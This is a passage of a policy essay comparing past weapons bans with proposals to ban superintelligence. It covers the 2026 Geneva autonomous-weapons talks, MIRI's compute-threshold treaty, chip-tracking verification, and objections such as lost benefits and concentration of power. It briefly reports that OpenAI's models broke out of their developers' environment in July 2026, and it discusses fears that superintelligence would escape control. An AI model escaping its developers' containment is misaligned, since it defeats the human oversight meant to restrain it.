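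Nonbinding rules can still restrain armies, but the great powers have been weakening these too. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by China's state news agency on a Washington Post investigation, describes the last day of a September meeting in Geneva, when American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted from a draft. One would have had a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike, and another would have required the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers, who made changes faster than small delegations could follow. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) also reports the removal of human review. The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained similar safeguards, but in June President Trump had ordered the department to update it, so American diplomats may have been avoiding an international promise to keep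 safeguards that their government was about to drop at home.

Critics of regulation worry that it would make autonomous weapons respectable. In its working paper, the United States already argues that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" and that states should not "hamper responsible innovation." A permissive treaty would strengthen this defense. Governments defended self-destructing mines in much the same way.

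However, existing law already provides some of this respectability. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia holds that humans must remain accountable for lethal force but that each state may decide how. In a statement to the UN, Russia found no convincing reason for new restrictions and called even talks on "responsible" use premature. The United States and Russia both cite the laws of war as a reason not to add to them, which is one sign that an old rule is protecting a weapon. But both also have obvious military reasons to refuse new rules, so the old law may be only an excuse.

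### The decision in Geneva

The convention's review conference opened on November 16, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By midweek, the campaign had counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States wanted five more years of expert work toward a nonbinding text. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had reported in September that Russia, India and Turkey also preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty.

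Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is detailed. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

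The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement," while admitting that others might view it less favorably. The United States did accept two years instead of five, and a text that could still become law. But the agreement restricts nobody in the meantime, and activists told ABC News that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though armies have not adopted them widely. If weapons become harder to regulate once armies have built their plans around them, as Watts found, a rule in 2028 will face more resistance than one in 2026 would have.

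Supporters could bypass the objectors. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that 65 of the convention's parties, a bare majority, could convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as the landmine campaigners did. Either route would probably produce a stronger treaty, but fewer major military powers would join. Countries near Russia have just shown how hard it is to keep a ban when a threatening neighbor is outside it.

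### What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

Campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Their proposals differ in how they define what would be banned.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition that governments would lift only after broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and with strong public support. Superintelligence describes a finished system, which no inspector can measure before it exists. The institute's president was more specific in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), demanding a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. For all other systems, Aguirre wanted companies to obtain one license before development and another before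 release. Aguirre also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm and the exclusion of companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, would also forbid some steps toward superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years. It would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems capable of breaking out of the environment in which their developers run them. OpenAI's models broke out in July 2026, so this last ban would apply to AI that companies have already built. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot."

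*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would set limits based on computing power. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to keep the chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so people could own a few without being able to break the limit quickly.

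Bills in Congress have been narrower. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards. That would restrict the supply of computing power, but companies could still train larger models in existing data centers. The draft Senate bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models came closer to a ban, though it set no permanent limit on what anyone could build.

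### The weapons record applied to a ban

These plans have mixed results on the five questions drawn from the history of weapons. They do well on naming a point at which development must stop, while the Geneva agreement on autonomous weapons names none. MIRI's number is the clearest. "The most dangerous capabilities," in Aguirre's list, leaves regulators to decide where the limit falls. Companies already use AI in their own research, so a halt to self-improvement would need to specify how much AI help is allowed.

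Outsiders could check whether some of the rules were being followed. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and about as much electricity as a town. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could track chips from the factory, much as governments once used satellites to count missile silos. They would have more trouble telling what the chips were being used for, because the same data center could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

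Counting chips could also fail as counting launchers did under SALT, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper from Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 64 times as many. MIRI's draft addresses this by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer. But research needs few people and little equipment, and the Soviet Union hid an entire biological weapons program after promising not to have one. The limit on chips therefore looks enforceable for some years, but the ban on research looks much less so.

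All three plans improve on the companies' frameworks in who judges compliance. MIRI wants international inspectors, and Aguirre wants governments to issue the licenses. A government is independent of the companies, but it still has a stake in the AI race because it may want their models for its own army or economy. International inspectors would reduce that problem if governments let them into the data centers.

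A ban would also have to bind rival countries, and the two most important, the United States and China, have only begun to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. According to Aguirre, that same week 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

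Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing any, and that China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control." The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

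None of this limits what either country may train. The incident channel could still matter, because governments that plan to restrain each other need a way to tell an accident from cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later, although they had been negotiating over nuclear testing for years.

Finally, a ban could create an approved class of products. Under MIRI's draft, people could go on using existing models. Competitors couldn't release anything better while the ban lasted, so the companies that own the best models would keep their lead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left five countries with nuclear weapons. That might win the companies' support for a ban, but it might also give them a reason to resist if inspectors later decided that a model already on sale was too dangerous.

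### Where AI differs from the banned weapons

Supply is the strongest reason to think advanced AI could be banned as some weapons were. Only a few companies can build frontier models, most of them in two countries, and they depend on equipment that is expensive, bulky and difficult to copy. More than fifty countries produced landmines, which cost a few dollars each. By this measure, a ban on training very large models would be easier to police than the landmine ban.

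The comparison is much weaker when it comes to demand. No civilian needed a landmine, and armies could find substitutes. But more than a billion people use AI, and the methods that might produce superintelligence are largely the same ones that improve the products they like. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar overlap by defining weapons by their purpose. That would not work here, because campaigners fear that superintelligence would escape its makers' control whatever purpose they built it for.

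Governments also have no agreed line for AI like "no gas," which soldiers could recognize without instruments. A limit such as 10²⁴ training operations is precise, but there is no obvious difference between models just above and just below it, and negotiators could as easily propose a limit ten times higher. Each exception would make the next harder to refuse. "No training of new general-purpose models" would be a simpler line, but it would also forbid many harmless models.

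Campaigners for a ban on advanced AI also have less evidence of harm than campaigners against landmines had. The landmine ban followed years of photographs from Cambodia and Afghanistan, while nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. States did ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them, but the injury was easy to imagine and few armies wanted the weapon. The hacking incidents of 2026 gave campaigners some evidence, but a break-in at a software company is far less serious than the extinction they warn about.

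Military value may be the biggest difference between advanced AI and the weapons that were banned. A government has more reason to want superintelligence than it ever had to want poison gas if it thinks the technology would give it a lasting advantage over every rival, but no reason to build it first if it thinks nobody could control it. The chances of a ban depend heavily on which view the leaders in Washington and Beijing come to hold. In race models, too, rivals hold back most readily when they expect the danger to fall on themselves.

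### Objections to a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that a country that stopped developing advanced AI would lose to one that didn't. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, as Gan's model of a lab that slows down alone suggests. Supporters reply that they want an agreement between rivals, with inspections. That answers the objection only if the inspections work and someone can stop a state that refuses to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it would be reckless against a nuclear power. A ban that included the United States and China would depend on each preferring mutual restraint to a race, and neither has yet tested whether the other does.

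A ban could also concentrate power, which Carlsmith considers a danger of any badly designed slowdown. Inspectors who controlled every cluster of more than sixteen chips would have authority over universities and small companies as well as frontier developers. If a government exempted its own laboratories, it would gain a monopoly on the technology the ban was meant to prevent. Supporters answer that the race is already concentrating power, because whoever won it would control the most capable system in the world. They are right that the race leads to concentrated power, but inspectors could still abuse their authority. A ban that exempted no one would be safer, but it would be harder to persuade governments to sign it.

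A ban would mean giving up the benefits of advanced AI. Supporters find this objection the hardest to dismiss because it holds even if the ban works perfectly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, aging. If people could expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it were built safely, developing it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent.

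That calculation compares superintelligence with never having it, but the proposed bans would mostly last for a limited time or until it is safe. Delay looks better by the same standard. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Even if superintelligence would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people alive today than would die during the wait. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in that chance. But this assumes that researchers would use the time to make AI safer, and a ban strict enough to stop dangerous research might also stop some safety research.

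Aguirre replies that people can have "controllable AI tools" that cure diseases without superintelligence. Existing models and specialized ones would remain useful under a ban, but no one knows whether they could deliver most of what superintelligence might. The people who hope for the most from superintelligence are the least likely to accept these tools as a substitute.

### Would regulation now make a later ban easier?

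Past weapons bans suggest that a partial ban can either lead to a full one or delay it. The ban on using poison gas helped lead to a ban on possessing it, but the partial ban on nuclear tests probably delayed a full one.

Whether regulating AI makes a later ban easier depends largely on what the regulation requires people to build. A ban on large training runs would need a register of chips, inspectors who understand data centers, and officials with the legal power to refuse permission. Governments have few of these today. A licensing law would create all three, even if the first regulators approved nearly every application, and a later government could use them to stop development. Disclosure laws such as California's create much less, though the incident reports they require could supply some of the evidence that campaigners for a ban now lack.

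Regulation would make a ban harder if it gave companies legal protections they could later defend in court or in Congress, such as immunity for licensed models or a federal law that stopped states from passing stricter rules. It could also reduce public opposition, as the test ban did, by stopping visible accidents while the underlying research continued. A rule that prevented another attack like the one on Hugging Face would be worth having for its own sake, but campaigners would lose the kind of warning they rely on.

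Most of AI's entrenchment comes from business activity rather than regulation. Companies are building data centers, selling shares to the public and putting AI into more of people's daily work, all of which makes a halt harder. Campaigners who rejected a useful regulation to wait for a ban would therefore take a larger risk than the governments that rejected the 2011 protocol on cluster munitions when a treaty banning them was already in force. Autonomous weapons carry a similar risk. If the states that want binding rules spend two years on the Geneva text and get nothing, they will have to start again when armies own many more of the weapons.
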